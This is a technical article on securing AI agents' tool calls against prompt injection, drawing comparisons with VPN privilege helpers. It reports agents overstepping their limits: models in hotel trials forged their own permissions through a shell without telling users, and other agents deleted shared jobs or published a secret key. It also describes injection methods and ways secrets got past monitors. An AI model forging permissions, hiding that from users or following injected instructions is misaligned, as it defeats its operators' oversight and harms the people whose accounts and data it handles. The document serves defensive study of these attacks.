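AWS, Amazon's cloud division, released a ready-made version for general use in March 2026. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026), it works outside the agent's code, at a gateway that intercepts each tool call and evaluates it against the customer's policies. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* adds that the gateway blocks everything the policies don't allow. The gateway can only check calls that go through it, so if a developer connects a tool by another route,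 calls made that way go unchecked.

Other developers put a proxy in front of the payment service. The proxy adds the secret key to the agent's requests, so the model never sees the key and can't leak it. *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (Zorz, 2026) quotes Vinay Thakker, the chief technology officer of KloudStax, calling a proxy that does this for any request "a confused deputy waiting for instructions". Such a proxy would add a valid key to the stranger's payout call, and the call would go through.

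### How often models attempt such calls

The missing check matters because injected instructions can lead models to attempt unauthorised calls. Mellafe Zuvic reports a test of 27 models in which an injected instruction presented a harmful action as a necessary step in the user's task. The average rate of attempts was 0.603 for 12 cheaper models, which a company might choose for high-volume routine work, and 0.189 for 15 flagship models.

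An attempt means that the model issued an unauthorised tool call or revealed a marker that the test had planted as a stand-in for a secret. The test environment blocked any real effect. The attempt rates therefore do not measure successful theft, because in a working product the call would still have to pass any runtime checks.

Both models attempted the action far more often when the instruction was disguised to fit the task. In separate runs, GLM-4.7 attempted it 28% of the time with a crude instruction and every time with a disguised one. For Mistral Large, the rate rose from under 3% to 46%.

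Results also varied widely around the averages. Gemini 3.1 Pro never attempted an unauthorised call, GPT-4o mini always did, and both groups included models with high rates. All the attacks came from one author's collection, and some of the models were well behind the best available. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark from October, provides a rough cross-check. Its automated judge found that 19.6% of attacked runs across 19 models ended with the agent compromised. GPT-5 still finished the user's task in 94.3% of attacked runs, often carrying out the injected instruction as if the task required it. A user who receives the work they asked for may have no reason to check further.

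The newest models can do far better. In July 2026, Trajectory Labs tested coding agents with 72 injection scenarios, ten times each. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), attacks succeeded 0.09% of the time on average against its latest models without additional safeguards, and 19.03% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with full access. Anthropic commissioned the test, and the ranking may not hold for later models. But the rates differ by a factor of about 200, so a company that switches models to save money could expose itself to many more successful attacks without changing its runtime. The result of a check on the account number doesn't depend on which model made the call.

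### The five stages of ScopeGate

Mellafe Zuvic built such a check, called ScopeGate, and published its code. It sits between the model and the tools, and no language model takes part in its decisions. Each call goes through these stages in order:

1. Scope: the policy must list the tool. ScopeGate refuses a tool that the policy doesn't mention, including a misspelled version of one that it does.
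2. Authorisation: if the policy restricts a value, such as an account, customer or web address, the value in the call must be on the approved list.
3. Money ceiling: for payments and refunds, the amount must be an ordinary number between zero and a set maximum.
4. Idempotency: an operation with real effects must come with a key that the runtime, not the model, has assigned to it. A payment service can use the key to recognise a repeated request and avoid paying twice.
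5. Default deny: ScopeGate allows a call only if it has passed every earlier stage, and treats any error in the check itself as a refusal.

The shop's payout call passes the first stage but fails the second. Mellafe Zuvic tested this case with LangChain and a mock payment system. LangChain's normal process changed the payout account to the attacker's. With ScopeGate in place, the same call failed at the authorisation stage and the tool never ran.

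He then tried 48 unusual variations, including altered characters, wrong data types, strange amounts and missing keys, and ScopeGate rejected them all. An earlier version had allowed a call whose amount was NaN, a special value that programming languages use for results that aren't numbers. That version checked whether the amount was above the ceiling, but comparing NaN with an ordinary number comes out false, so it allowed the call. The current version requires the amount to be within the permitted range, which NaN isn't. NordVPN's developers learned a similar lesson from their configuration filter, which checked for what was forbidden instead of what was acceptable.

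In another test, an attacking model received the reason for each refusal and had 40 tries at getting past ScopeGate. It made 29 unauthorised calls, and ScopeGate refused them all. When two cheaper models were given a message that imitated a common kind of business email fraud, they attempted the payout in all ten trials, but no attempt succeeded.

The refusals of the attacker's account are weaker evidence than they look, because the account wasn't on the list and a working check would refuse it however often a model tried. The 48 variations are better evidence because they tested the matching itself, which failed once. The tests give little evidence of how often ScopeGate would block legitimate work. It allowed all ten legitimate calls in the main control test, but with so few calls, that result is compatible with a true error rate as high as 26%. A shop that often takes on new suppliers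 would also see correct payments fail until somebody updated the list.

Mellafe Zuvic describes the control as containment rather than a cure. The model can still follow the instructions in the email or give the user false information, and the control has no effect on tools that the agent can reach without going through it.

### Keeping the policy where the model can't write

The list of approved accounts protects the shop only if the model cannot change it. Suppose the list comes from the shop's supplier database, and the agent also has a tool for updating supplier records. The email could lead the agent to change the database first, and the payout call would then pass.

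Mellafe Zuvic requires that approved accounts, limits and other rules come from data the operator controls and stay fixed throughout a conversation. No part of them may come from a model's output, even indirectly. If the model could extend its own permissions, text that corrupted a tool call could also corrupt the rule used to check it. ProtonVPN's second patch served the same purpose by moving the configuration file to a folder that ordinary users can't write to.

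The facts that a rule relies on need the same protection. In one of AWS's examples, a shop gives a bulk discount to platinum customers who order at least 50 items. The customer's tier comes from a signed token that the model can't alter, but the model supplies the quantity in the tool call. AWS points out that the policy will reject any quantity outside the permitted range, but the policy can't verify that the quantity is correct. If a platinum customer orders five items and the model writes 50, the policy allows the discount. To prevent that, the tool or the gateway would have to look up the real order.

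AWS doesn't follow the strictest form of Mellafe Zuvic's rule, because its product lets an administrator describe a policy in ordinary English, which a language model then translates into Cedar, AWS's policy language. Other software checks the draft for tools that don't exist, conditions that nothing could meet, and rules that allow or refuse everything. This is much safer than taking rules from a model that is reading strangers' email, because the administrator writes the text that the model translates.

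These checks still can't detect a rule that is consistent but wrong. In AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, the stated requirement is that one named employee may make refunds of $500 or less, but the policy below it allows only amounts under $500. That error would only inconvenience a customer owed exactly $500, but a policy that mistakenly set the limit at $5,000 would be just as consistent. A person who knows the intended limit should therefore read the finished policy before anyone uses it.

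### A refund limit and the total it allows

A limit on each call doesn't limit the total. Suppose the shop's agent can issue refunds, with a ceiling of $100 per call. A hijacked agent that makes 50 refunds of $100 stays within the ceiling every time, and the shop loses

50 × $100 = $5,000

ScopeGate's money stage checks each amount separately, so it would allow all 50 refunds. The idempotency stage wouldn't help if the runtime assigned a new key to each one, because they are separate refunds, not repeats of the same refund.

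The shop therefore also needs a cumulative limit, for example $500 a day. The first five refunds would go through and the sixth would fail. This is harder to enforce because the check needs a record of earlier calls. Cedar evaluates each request separately and always gives the same answer to the same request. This makes its policies easy to analyse, but they cannot add up amounts across requests. In the summer of 2026, AWS released an extended language called Dogwood that can refer to an agent's past calls, count them and keep running totals.

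InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) explains how a limit on a running total can fail when an agent makes several calls at the same time. Suppose the total may not exceed $5,000 and three transfers of $2,000 arrive together. A policy that adds up completed transfers gets a total of zero each time and allows all three, or $6,000. A policy that adds up requested transfers refuses the third. The two policies differ by a single word, and both work correctly when the transfers arrive one after another.

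The total also restarts with each new session, a limitation AWS acknowledges. According to *Temporal policies*, AWS's documentation for these rules, the history covers a single session, and the software that calls the gateway supplies the session's identifier. If the shop sets its $500 limit per session and the agent can open ten sessions, the agent can again spend $5,000. A developer can reduce the problem by assigning sessions in ordinary code that the model can't control, and by keeping an overall limit with the payment service.

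The daily limit is also hard to set. A busy support desk may have good reasons to refund more than $500 a day, but a limit high enough never to block legitimate refunds would also let a thief take a lot. The shop could add a rule that total refunds on an order may never exceed what the customer paid for it. This rule doesn't require an estimate of refund volume, and it stops anyone from draining the account through one small purchase.

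Money is the simplest case in which acceptable calls add up to an unacceptable result, but there are others. *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to copy a configuration file from one project to another, and later to publish the new project. The file contains a secret key, so the agent publishes the key. The paper reports that this happened with Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Haiku. Either action alone would have been fine. Dogwood's history could be used to enforce a rule against sending anything outside the company after the agent has opened confidential files, but that rule would also block a lot of ordinary work.

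### Permitted calls that the user didn't want

Suppose a support worker asks the agent whether a customer is due a refund on an $80 order. The agent finds that the parcel arrived late and refunds the $80. The checks are all correct, and they all pass, because the worker is allowed to make refunds, the customer paid for the order, the amount is below the ceiling and the day's total is still low. But the worker had only asked a question, and was planning to offer a replacement.

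No attacker is involved here, and real agents make this kind of error. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes several from the company's records of its own staff using Claude Code, its programming agent. One user said "cancel my job", and the agent looked through the jobs on a shared cluster, picked the one with the most similar name and tried to delete it. Another asked it to "clean up old branches" (old lines of work in a code project), and the agent set about deleting copies on the shared server, though the user may have meant only those on their own machine.

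A more detailed policy would catch some of these. For example, a rule that people may delete only their own jobs protects their colleagues' jobs. It doesn't help a user with two jobs whose agent deletes the wrong one, because the user has the right to delete either. To catch that mistake, the policy would have to specify which job the user meant, and nobody recorded that in advance.

Anthropic has a second model judge each action against the user's request. This reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic withholds what the agent wrote about its own actions, so that the agent can't persuade the reviewer to approve them, and the results of earlier tool calls, which might contain a stranger's instructions. The reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary calls by Anthropic staff. It missed 17%, or about nine, of 52 real cases where an agent had gone beyond what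 its user wanted.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had agreed to it. For instance, a request to tidy up a proposed code change doesn't obviously include permission to overwrite the project's history. ScopeGate avoids this mistake because it doesn't interpret requests, but for the same reason it could have caught each of the nine misses only if someone had already written a rule against the action. A runtime can require a call to pass both the reviewer and ScopeGate.

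### Asking the user

The runtime can also ask the user to authorise a call instead of applying a rule, because the user knows what they wanted. VPN clients typically ask for approval only once, at installation. This is reasonable if the helper does a few predictable things for one program, although IPVanish's users had in effect also approved whatever an attacker's program would later request. An agent's actions change with every task, so developers have often made it ask about each action.

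LangChain, for instance, offers an approval step that developers can switch on. According to its documentation, a reviewer can approve, edit, reject or respond to the call, and the developer can limit the step to calls whose values meet a condition. The shop could use this to pause a payout change only when the account is new.

Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tried five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June. The agents tended towards one of two extremes, interrupting the user often or letting a model decide what to allow for reasons the user couldn't see. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode required approval for every action that a permission covered, and the researchers found no way to give it in advance. Its agent mode, which operates a remote browser, had no permission settings for that browser.

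Anthropic reported in August 2026 that users accepted 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, up from 93% in its earlier account. Those users weren't necessarily careless, since most of the commands were probably safe. But 62% of users had at some point turned the prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything the user can. Either choice replaces approval of each action with something like the single approval a VPN user gives at installation, except that it covers much more.

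In a better test, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers who believed they were taking part in a coding study, and once in each session replaced the text of a prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Claude Code's automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands.

Anthropic published these figures to justify making automated review the default, so it had an interest in the result. The testers were also working in a practice environment, where a mistake would have had no consequences for them, and people probably take more care with their own files. Even so, a rate of 17% at the start of a session is very low, and tiredness can't explain it.

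Programmers consider themselves more careful. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 107 software practitioners about permission prompts. Of these, 47.7% said they read the prompts carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them, 20.6% said they approved by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the purpose of using an agent to work faster.

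### What people see when they approve

Approval prompts often omit information the user needs to decide. A coding agent typically shows the command it wants to run, and the user has to work out what it would do. Even a short command can be hard to judge if it runs a script, because the command doesn't show what the script contains. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files. In 31 of them, the user had approved a command without being able to tell what it would do. In 80, the agent's actions had been approved automatically.

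Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested clearer prompts on people who didn't work in software. Each prompt described the action in plain language and included the data, recipient or amount. The 113 participants supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its instructions. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the actions that went beyond instructions.

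That is far better than 13.6%, though the two studies differed in many other ways, so the wording of the prompts may not be the main reason. Participants asked to approve each action were also selective: 88% let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, but only 35% let it read their bank transactions and 21% let it announce their trip publicly. Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes, since a person offered $12 travel insurance can decide on the spot to buy it.

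Yan also had some participants set rules beforehand for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information, with a choice of "allow", "ask" or "never". They chose "ask" for 81.4% of the rules, then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. This group blocked only about 40% of excessive actions overall. Setting their own rules gave participants little protection because they left most decisions until the agent was already at work.

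The source of the words in an approval prompt also matters. If the model writes the explanation just after reading a stranger's email about a new bank, it may repeat the stranger's story to the user as its own. Stripe's *Guardrails for money movement* shows developers how to pause an agent before a refund and request a person's approval, together with a language model's assessment of the case. The pause is reliable because ordinary code imposes it. The assessment may help, but the person also needs to see the amount and the recipient taken directly from the tool call.

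The runtime must then carry out exactly the call that the user saw. One practitioner whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed approved an action expecting one thing, but the agent did another.

### Approving only what can't be undone

If people pay little attention to hundreds of prompts, one solution is to show them only the most important ones. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimated, from nearly a million tool calls by its customers' agents, that only 0.8% were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, a user who approved only irreversible calls would make about four decisions in a 500-call task. The user can undo mistakes in the other calls, for example by restoring a file or reversing an edit.

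People seem to engage more when they have something substantial to judge. Anthropic found that Claude Code users reject 39% of plans for a whole piece of work, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Many of the plan rejections are presumably about quality rather than safety, but they show that users were reading the plans. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 76.6% of respondents reported looking more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges.

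The evidence that fewer prompts lead to better decisions is weaker. For one group in Yan's study, a model approved the harmless actions, so participants saw ten prompts instead of 18. They blocked 53.9% of the excessive actions, no better than the group that saw all 18 prompts. Eighteen prompts may be too few to tire anyone, so the study doesn't rule out a benefit over a long working day. Anthropic's testers did get worse as the prompts accumulated, but they had started from a very low level.

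It can also be hard to tell which actions are irreversible. Anthropic's 0.8% figure is a language model's estimate, based on single calls without the rest of the task. Reading a file changes nothing, but if its contents later leave the company, nobody can get them back. A command that runs a script is harder to classify than a named tool such as "send payment", because the script could do anything. For some agents, nearly every action is irreversible. An agent that answers customers' emails would need approval for each reply, and a person approving 200 replies a day would soon approve them without checking.

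Such agents need rules for routine cases and a person for the exceptions. The shop could let its agent refund up to $100 to the customer's original card, within the daily total, and send everything else to staff. Thakker similarly recommends that agents managing computer systems have separate permissions for proposing a change and applying it, so that the agent can prepare the change but a person reviews it as they would a colleague's work. For the payout account, the agent could fill in the new details, but someone in finance would have to confirm them with the bank or a colleague before the change took effect.

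## Giving the privileged part fewer powers and a narrower interface

Rules and approvals can block bad requests, but some will get through. Developers can limit the damage by removing rights that the privileged part doesn't need and by reducing what the front end can request. The open-source VPN projects OpenVPN and WireGuard have done this on Windows, and researchers have recently tried similar designs for AI agents.

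### OpenVPN's interactive service

Unlike the NordVPN and ProtonVPN clients of 2018, OpenVPN's own Windows client runs the main program under the user's account. Its privileged helper, called the interactive service, handles only steps such as adding a route.

Scripts attached to a connection therefore run with joe's rights too, as OpenVPN explains in its notes on the service. NordVPN stopped its customers from using dangerous scripts, while OpenVPN kept scripts but reduced their privileges.

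The helper relies on Windows to identify the user. According to an early description on the OpenVPN wiki, Windows can pass the user's credentials across the channel in a way that nobody can fake. These credentials identify the user's account rather than a particular program, which is enough if the helper gives the user's programs only what the user is allowed to have.

Joe's programs could still misuse the helper to redirect the computer's traffic, as James Yonan warned during its design. The configuration file largely determines which server the client connects to and which routes it requests, so the helper restricts where that file may be. By default, the file must be in a folder inside OpenVPN's installation folder, where Windows normally lets only administrators add files. To use a file from anywhere else, joe must belong to the computer's Administrators group or to a group called "OpenVPN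 Administrators". An employer can therefore choose which VPNs most staff may use, and let a few people choose their own without giving them control of the whole machine.

The project has also reduced the rights of a separate Windows service that starts connections automatically. The service has run without elevated privileges since version 2.7.0, according to OpenVPN.

### Flaws in a narrow helper

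The folder rule failed more than once in 2026. NVD's *CVE-2026-63649 Detail* (2026), published on 14 August, describes a flaw that let a logged-in user load a configuration file from any folder. The helper checked the options in each request against a list of permitted ones, but specially written options could get past the check. The flaw dated back to version 2.4.0, the first release with the interactive service.

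OpenVPN's developers fixed it in version 2.7.6, but that version had another flaw with the same effect. According to Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-78043* (2026), published on 7 September, a user could get around the rule with a specially written file path. A third entry, Debian's *CVE-2026-81830*, covers versions 2.4.0 to 2.6.22 and also lists incorrect checking of file paths as the cause, so it may describe a similar mistake in the older code.

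These failures did limited harm. The first flaw has a severity score of 4.1 and the second 5.6, compared with 8.8 for NordVPN's in 2018, although NordVPN's score uses an older version of the scale. According to the Linux news site Linuxiac's *OpenVPN 2.7.6 Released with Security Fixes for Windows and mbedTLS*, the first flaw didn't let users read files that Windows would otherwise have stopped them from reading. The main program was still running as joe. He could break his employer's rule about VPNs, but a similar failure in NordVPN's filter would have given him control of the whole machine.

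Version 2.7.9, released on 5 November, fixed two more flaws in the Windows service, according to Linuxiac's *OpenVPN 2.7.9 Fixes Two Security Vulnerabilities, Improves Linux Networking* (2026). The first was that the helper didn't strictly filter user-defined environment variables, which are named settings that a program receives from whatever starts it, before passing them on. The second was in how the helper read the command line, the text containing the options for the main program. The helper and the main program now use the same Windows function to split that text into options. Before the fix, they could apparently split it differently, which is the kind of mismatch that defeated NordVPN's filter.

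The same release protects the main program from tampering while it runs. Windows gives every process an integrity level, and a process at a lower level normally can't modify one at a higher level. The main program now runs at a high level, so it should be harder for malware in joe's account to take over the program and send requests through it. Laise attacked Cato's client by controlling a genuine process in this way. According to Linuxiac's *OpenVPN 2.7.10 Fixes Security Vulnerabilities and DCO Crashes* (2026), version 2.7.9 also introduced an error that could stop some Windows clients from connecting, and the developers fixed it on 2 December.

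Other flaws in the helper have been more serious. In March 2024, the project disclosed four vulnerabilities, one of them in the communication between the main program and the helper. Attackers could combine them to run code remotely and gain higher privileges on the machine, according to *Vulnerabilities in OpenVPN* (2024), an advisory from CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service for EU institutions. The helper accepts only a few kinds of request, but the code that reads them runs with full rights, and an error in that code can give an attacker all of those rights.

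### WireGuard's client for Windows

WireGuard, the protocol that IPVanish uses by default, has its own Windows client. *Attack Surface*, an undated document in which WireGuard's developers list the client's possible weak points, describes two background services that run as Local System. A manager service starts and stops connections. For each connection, a tunnel service creates and configures the virtual network interface.

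After its initial setup, the tunnel service gives up all but one of its Windows privileges, the special rights that let a program do things like load drivers or inspect other programs. An attacker who took over the service would still have a powerful account, but with fewer ways to use it. The service keeps the right to load drivers, which it needs to remove the network interface when it shuts down. The developers call this "rather unfortunate", since an attacker could use the right to escalate further, and they plan to move the interface removal to a separate process.

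The WireGuard client also limits who can send requests to its manager. The manager starts the user interface itself and gives it a channel with no name, so an unrelated program has nothing to connect to. OpenVPN's helper, by contrast, uses a channel with a fixed name, which other programs can look up. By default, WireGuard's manager starts the interface only for administrators, so a person who controls the interface could already change the computer's routes and has much less to gain from misusing the manager.

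Windows normally runs an administrator's programs with reduced rights until the user approves more, so malware in an administrator's account might still have rights to gain. WireGuard's interface runs at a high integrity level to keep such programs out. The developers expect this to work except against the "great variety of clever bypasses" in the latest version of Windows.

Joe can't use this client unless an administrator turns on a limited mode. Members of a Windows group called Network Configuration Operators then get a reduced interface, which doesn't let them edit connections or see the private keys that identify the computer to VPN servers. This mode exposes the manager to less-trusted users, and WireGuard acknowledges that they may be able to stop it from working, for example by using up its memory or sending data that it doesn't expect.

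The developers also admit a possible weakness in updates. The updater checks several signatures before installing a new version, but it has to close the file before the Windows installer can open it. They write that "hopefully" the folder's permissions stop anyone from replacing the file in between. Cato's Mac client had a similar gap.

An agent is useless if its runtime refuses every request from an untrusted front end, so WireGuard's limited mode is a better pattern for agents than its default. The runtime can accept the model's requests but offer it tools that leave out the most dangerous options.

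### A tool that can't name another hotel

Baig and colleagues removed the hotel identifier from their agent's tool interface. Ordinary code then decided which hotel a request concerned, and the agent never read another hotel's data through the tool.

Baig and colleagues also tried an easier defence, which kept the identifier and added a standing instruction never to retrieve another hotel's data. In trials with the plausible pretext, using Claude and three versions of GPT-5.6, the instruction worked all 33 times, matching the new tool. But 33 successes are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 10%, and the result could change with another model or a more persuasive request. They argue that removing the identifier gives a different kind of assurance, because the tool then can't accept a request for another hotel's data, however the model behaves.

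In production, however, the hotel service adds the restriction in its own code and connects to the database with an account that can read every hotel's data. Any code that reached the database by another route would have access to all of it. The service resembles OpenVPN's helper, which accepts a narrow range of requests but holds full rights.

In a stronger version, the account can read only restricted views of the underlying tables, so code that bypasses the restriction gets an error instead of data. This is closer to how WireGuard's tunnel service gives up its privileges. Baig and colleagues have tried it only on a local copy of the database's structure, because changing the production database needed separate approval.

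The narrow tool also had to restrict the records linked to each booking. The hotels share some guest records, so a booking at one hotel can point to a record that another hotel created. In the worst case the researchers measured, 15.72% of rows had such a link, and the linked records they inspected contained names and telephone numbers. A tool that restricted only the bookings would therefore have leaked personal data even if the model never named another hotel. The researchers' code adds the restriction to every linked table automatically, so someone writing a new tool can't forget it.

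### Checking the file instead of its name

A coding agent has to be able to name files, so its developers can't remove that choice. Commey (2026) argues in *Names Are Not Objects* that many flaws in such agents arise because a program checks a name when the effect depends on what the name refers to. A harmless-looking file in a project, for example, may be a link to a sensitive file elsewhere. Six coding assistants wrote to files in the user's home directory through such links, and their approval prompts showed only the link's name. ScopeGate can compare account numbers directly because an account number keeps referring to the same account, but a file name may refer to something else by the time a program uses it.

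Commey's system, Zero-Trust Agent Cells (ZTAC), confines the agent so that it can affect files, programs and the network only by sending requests to a separate program called the broker. The broker does the job of a VPN helper. When the agent asks to read a file, the broker:

1. works out which file the name leads to;
2. applies its rules to that file, whatever name the agent used; and
3. opens the file and confirms that it is the one it approved.

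If somebody has redirected the name in the meantime, the request fails because the permission belongs to the file rather than to its name, much as with Hardy's capabilities.

Commey tested ZTAC with 74 scripted attacks, assuming the attacker already had complete control of the agent. ZTAC blocked 58 attacks and held 14 for a person to review, and two succeeded. With a list of permitted tools and commands, similar to what many coding agents use, 66 of the attacks succeeded. When Commey removed the step that identifies the actual file, five more attacks got past ZTAC.

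The two successful attacks sent a secret to a permitted web address, once in encoded form and once in two halves. ZTAC scans outgoing data for keys but can't recognise every way of writing one. *DelegateGuard* proved a similar limit for monitors that ignore content.

While building the tests, Commey found eight flaws in ZTAC itself, and seven were mismatches between a name and what it referred to. In one, a reviewer approved a request to read a test certificate. The agent then redirected the name to a file of passwords, and the approval still worked. OpenVPN's folder rule probably failed for a related reason, since at least two of the three OpenVPN flaws involved file paths that the helper misinterpreted. Commey fixed all eight flaws in ZTAC, but says extending the tests kept revealing new cases.

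### Credentials for one task

In the final version of ZTAC, an approval covers one request on one file, expires after ten minutes and works only once. A developer can apply the same idea to an agent's credentials. The agent would get a token that covers only what the current task needs and expires when the task should be over, rather than one that covers everything it might do for joe.

WireGuard's tunnel service needs the right to load drivers only when it shuts down, but it holds that right for as long as the connection lasts. An agent that pays one invoice each morning has the same problem if it can make payments all day. Giving it a separate credential for that invoice could help, because it would then have no authority to pay anyone in the afternoon, even if an email arrived with instructions to do so.

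The hotel system could also use narrower credentials. In the trials by Baig and colleagues, the user was entitled to see three hotels but was working on one, and the session limited the agent to that hotel. The production system takes the permitted hotels from the user's signed credential, which lists every hotel the user manages. It therefore restricts the agent's access to hotels less than the system that did well in the trials. A credential issued for work on one hotel would restore the tighter limit.

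Giving a credential a short lifetime does less to protect against prompt injection than giving it a narrow scope. A short lifetime helps if someone steals a token and tries to use it the next day. But a malicious email takes effect while the agent is working on the task, when the credential is still valid. A payment takes only seconds, so an attacker can misuse a credential that covers every account even if it expires in ten minutes. A credential that can pay only a particular invoice, to an account the user has confirmed, is much safer even if it lasts a week.

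Somebody also has to decide what access a task needs. If the model can request any credential after reading a stranger's email, the email can influence the request. The safest option is for ordinary code to issue the credential, based on the user's instructions, before the agent reads anything else. This works for a request to summarise this month's invoices, but not for a request to find out why a customer is unhappy and fix the problem, because nobody knows in advance which records or actions the second task will require. The agent would have to ask for more authority along the way, and frequent requests would bring back the problem of people approving prompts without reading them.

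### Why a shell defeats a narrow interface

All these restrictions assume that the agent has no other way to act, but many agents also have a shell, which runs whatever command the model writes. Removing the hotel identifier from one tool achieves little if the model can use the shell to reach the database or change the settings that the tool depends on.

Models forged their permissions in 12 of the hotel trials. They could do this because the test program kept each session's permitted hotel in an ordinary file, and the agents had a shell that could write to it. Gemini 3.1 Pro forged its permissions in 11 of its 13 trials with the pretext, and an older GPT model did so in one of 13. None of the 12 agents told the user. Baig and colleagues' first detector flagged only sessions that used a different file, so it missed the seven cases in which the agent had edited the original.

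The real hotel system uses a signed credential instead, and it rejected all seven requests the researchers sent with missing, expired or altered credentials. That closes this route, but there can be many others through a shell.

Access to a shell didn't make every model misbehave. Claude never forged its permissions, and one Claude agent wrote that doing so would be "circumventing the control rather than working within it". To separate the shell's effect from the model's, the researchers ran Claude 15 times with a shell and 15 times without, and it stayed within its limits in all 30 runs. An agent can't rewrite a file without a way to write to it, but whether it does so when it can depends on the model. A company can decide today whether an agent has a shell, even though it can't easily predict how the next model will behave.

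Filtering the commands sent to a shell is unreliable because the shell can start an interpreter such as Python, which will run any code it is given. Commey concludes that no check on the text of a command can make such a general tool safe.

### Sandboxing the shell

The usual reply to this objection is sandboxing, in which the operating system limits what a program can reach, whatever commands it receives. A sandbox might let the program change files in one project folder but block access to the network and the user's other files. The developer no longer has to predict what a command will do, because the operating system checks each attempt to open a file or make a connection.

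OpenVPN let scripts run, but only with the user's rights. For a VPN client, this removes most of the danger, since the main concern is control of the whole machine. A local agent already runs with only the user's rights, so its sandbox has to allow less than the user's own account does.

The results also depend on what the sandbox encloses. The table compares several arrangements that Commey tested and shows how much ordinary work each one allowed. An operation is a single action, such as editing a file or running a test, and a workflow is a series of operations.

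| Protection | Attacks that succeeded, of 74 | Operations completed, of 46 | Workflows completed, of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74 | 46 | 7 |
| List of permitted tools and commands | 66 | 46 | 7 |
| The same list, with a sandbox around commands | 56 | 46 | 7 |
| ZTAC without the sandbox around the agent | 12 | 43 | 4 |
| Full ZTAC | 2 | 43 | 4 |

Commey modelled the sandbox in the third row on those in existing coding agents. It stopped only ten more attacks than the list alone, partly because commands inside it could still read any file on the computer. The agent's own program also ran outside the sandbox, so an attacker who controlled that program could open files and network connections directly. All eight attacks that used files the agent left behind for other software succeeded too. A code editor, for example, runs outside the sandbox and may automatically run a task that it finds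 in a project folder.

ZTAC runs the agent in a sandbox, and runs each program the broker starts in a separate sandbox with the same file rules. The agent's sandbox accounts for the difference between the last two rows. Without it, the agent could bypass the broker, and all ten attacks that did so succeeded. The broker's checks only protect the system if the agent cannot bypass them, which is the principle of complete mediation.

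The figures probably make ZTAC look somewhat better than it is. The same person designed the system and the attacks, the test project was small, and the existing products may have protections that the simplified versions lacked. Commey also used scripted requests instead of a working agent. But the attacks included re-creations of ten publicly disclosed incidents, of which ZTAC blocked seven and held three for review. The list of permitted commands stopped none of them, and adding the sandbox stopped four.

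A sandbox cannot detect whether the user wanted a permitted action. A coding agent has to be able to edit the project's code, which the developer will later run outside the sandbox. Commey accepts that no rule about files can solve this and that somebody has to review the changes.

### What users lose

ZTAC's protection also blocks legitimate work, and it completed only four of the seven workflows. One failure involved setting up a virtual environment, a common way to keep a Python project's software separate. Another was a build in which one program starts others, which ZTAC blocks so that nothing keeps running in the background after a request. The third used a form of commit (the command that records changes to code) that ZTAC blocks because it can include edits made after the reviewer's approval. Programmers can easily avoid this third failure by selecting the files first. The other two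 tasks are routine in software development, and many programmers would turn off a tool that prevented them.

A sandbox can also make an agent more useful. If ZTAC did not sandbox the programs it starts, it would have to refuse Python and similar tools altogether, and it would complete 35 operations instead of 43. The broker adds little delay, about 4 milliseconds for a simple request and up to 18 milliseconds for the programs Commey measured.

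The restrictions slowed the hotel system more. For a user with three hotels, a typical database query took 452 milliseconds with the production restrictions and 65 with a plain filter by hotel. For a user with 15 hotels, the restricted query took about ten seconds. Baig and colleagues attribute most of the delay to a missing index, which a database uses to find rows quickly. The stronger version, in which the database itself enforces the limit, took about 1.5 seconds for 20 hotels, so the company had deployed the option that was weaker and, for larger customers, slower.

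The narrower tool also prevents some legitimate work. In the trials with the plausible pretext, the user asked for a second hotel's figures to prepare a comparison, and was entitled to see both hotels. Baig and colleagues counted this as a leak because the session was about one hotel, but a real manager might need that comparison. Their design allows for a separate step in which the user's permitted hotels appear in a list and the service checks the choice. A malicious document can still influence the choice if the model makes it. Having the manager choose from an ordinary menu that the model can't operate avoids this and adds one click.

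## Keeping untrusted text out of privileged decisions

A narrow credential limits what an agent can do throughout a task. The runtime can also tighten those limits partway through, depending on whose text the model has read. David C reports a rule for this from an online discussion between the programmer Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes information from someone, "the privileges it has drops to that of the party". A model reading a stranger's email should therefore be able to do only what its user would let that stranger do.

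Under the privilege-drop rule, the runtime treats every tool call as though it came from the least trusted person whose text the model has read. A well-designed VPN helper similarly grants the interface only the access allowed to the user running it.

### An email assistant that loses rights as it reads

Suppose joe's assistant can read his mail and files, send messages and pay invoices, and he asks it what needs his attention this morning. A runtime that follows the rule would handle the request like this:

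1. Joe types his request. The model has read nothing but joe's words, so every tool is available.
2. The runtime fetches a message from joe's manager. The manager can see the team's files but can't pay bills from joe's account, so the runtime withdraws the payment tool and access to joe's private files.
3. The runtime fetches a message from a stranger. All a stranger can do is send joe something to read, so the runtime withdraws the remaining tools. The model can still write a summary for joe.
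4. Joe reads the summary and decides to pay one of the invoices. The runtime starts the model again with an empty context, adds joe's new instruction and makes the payment tool available.

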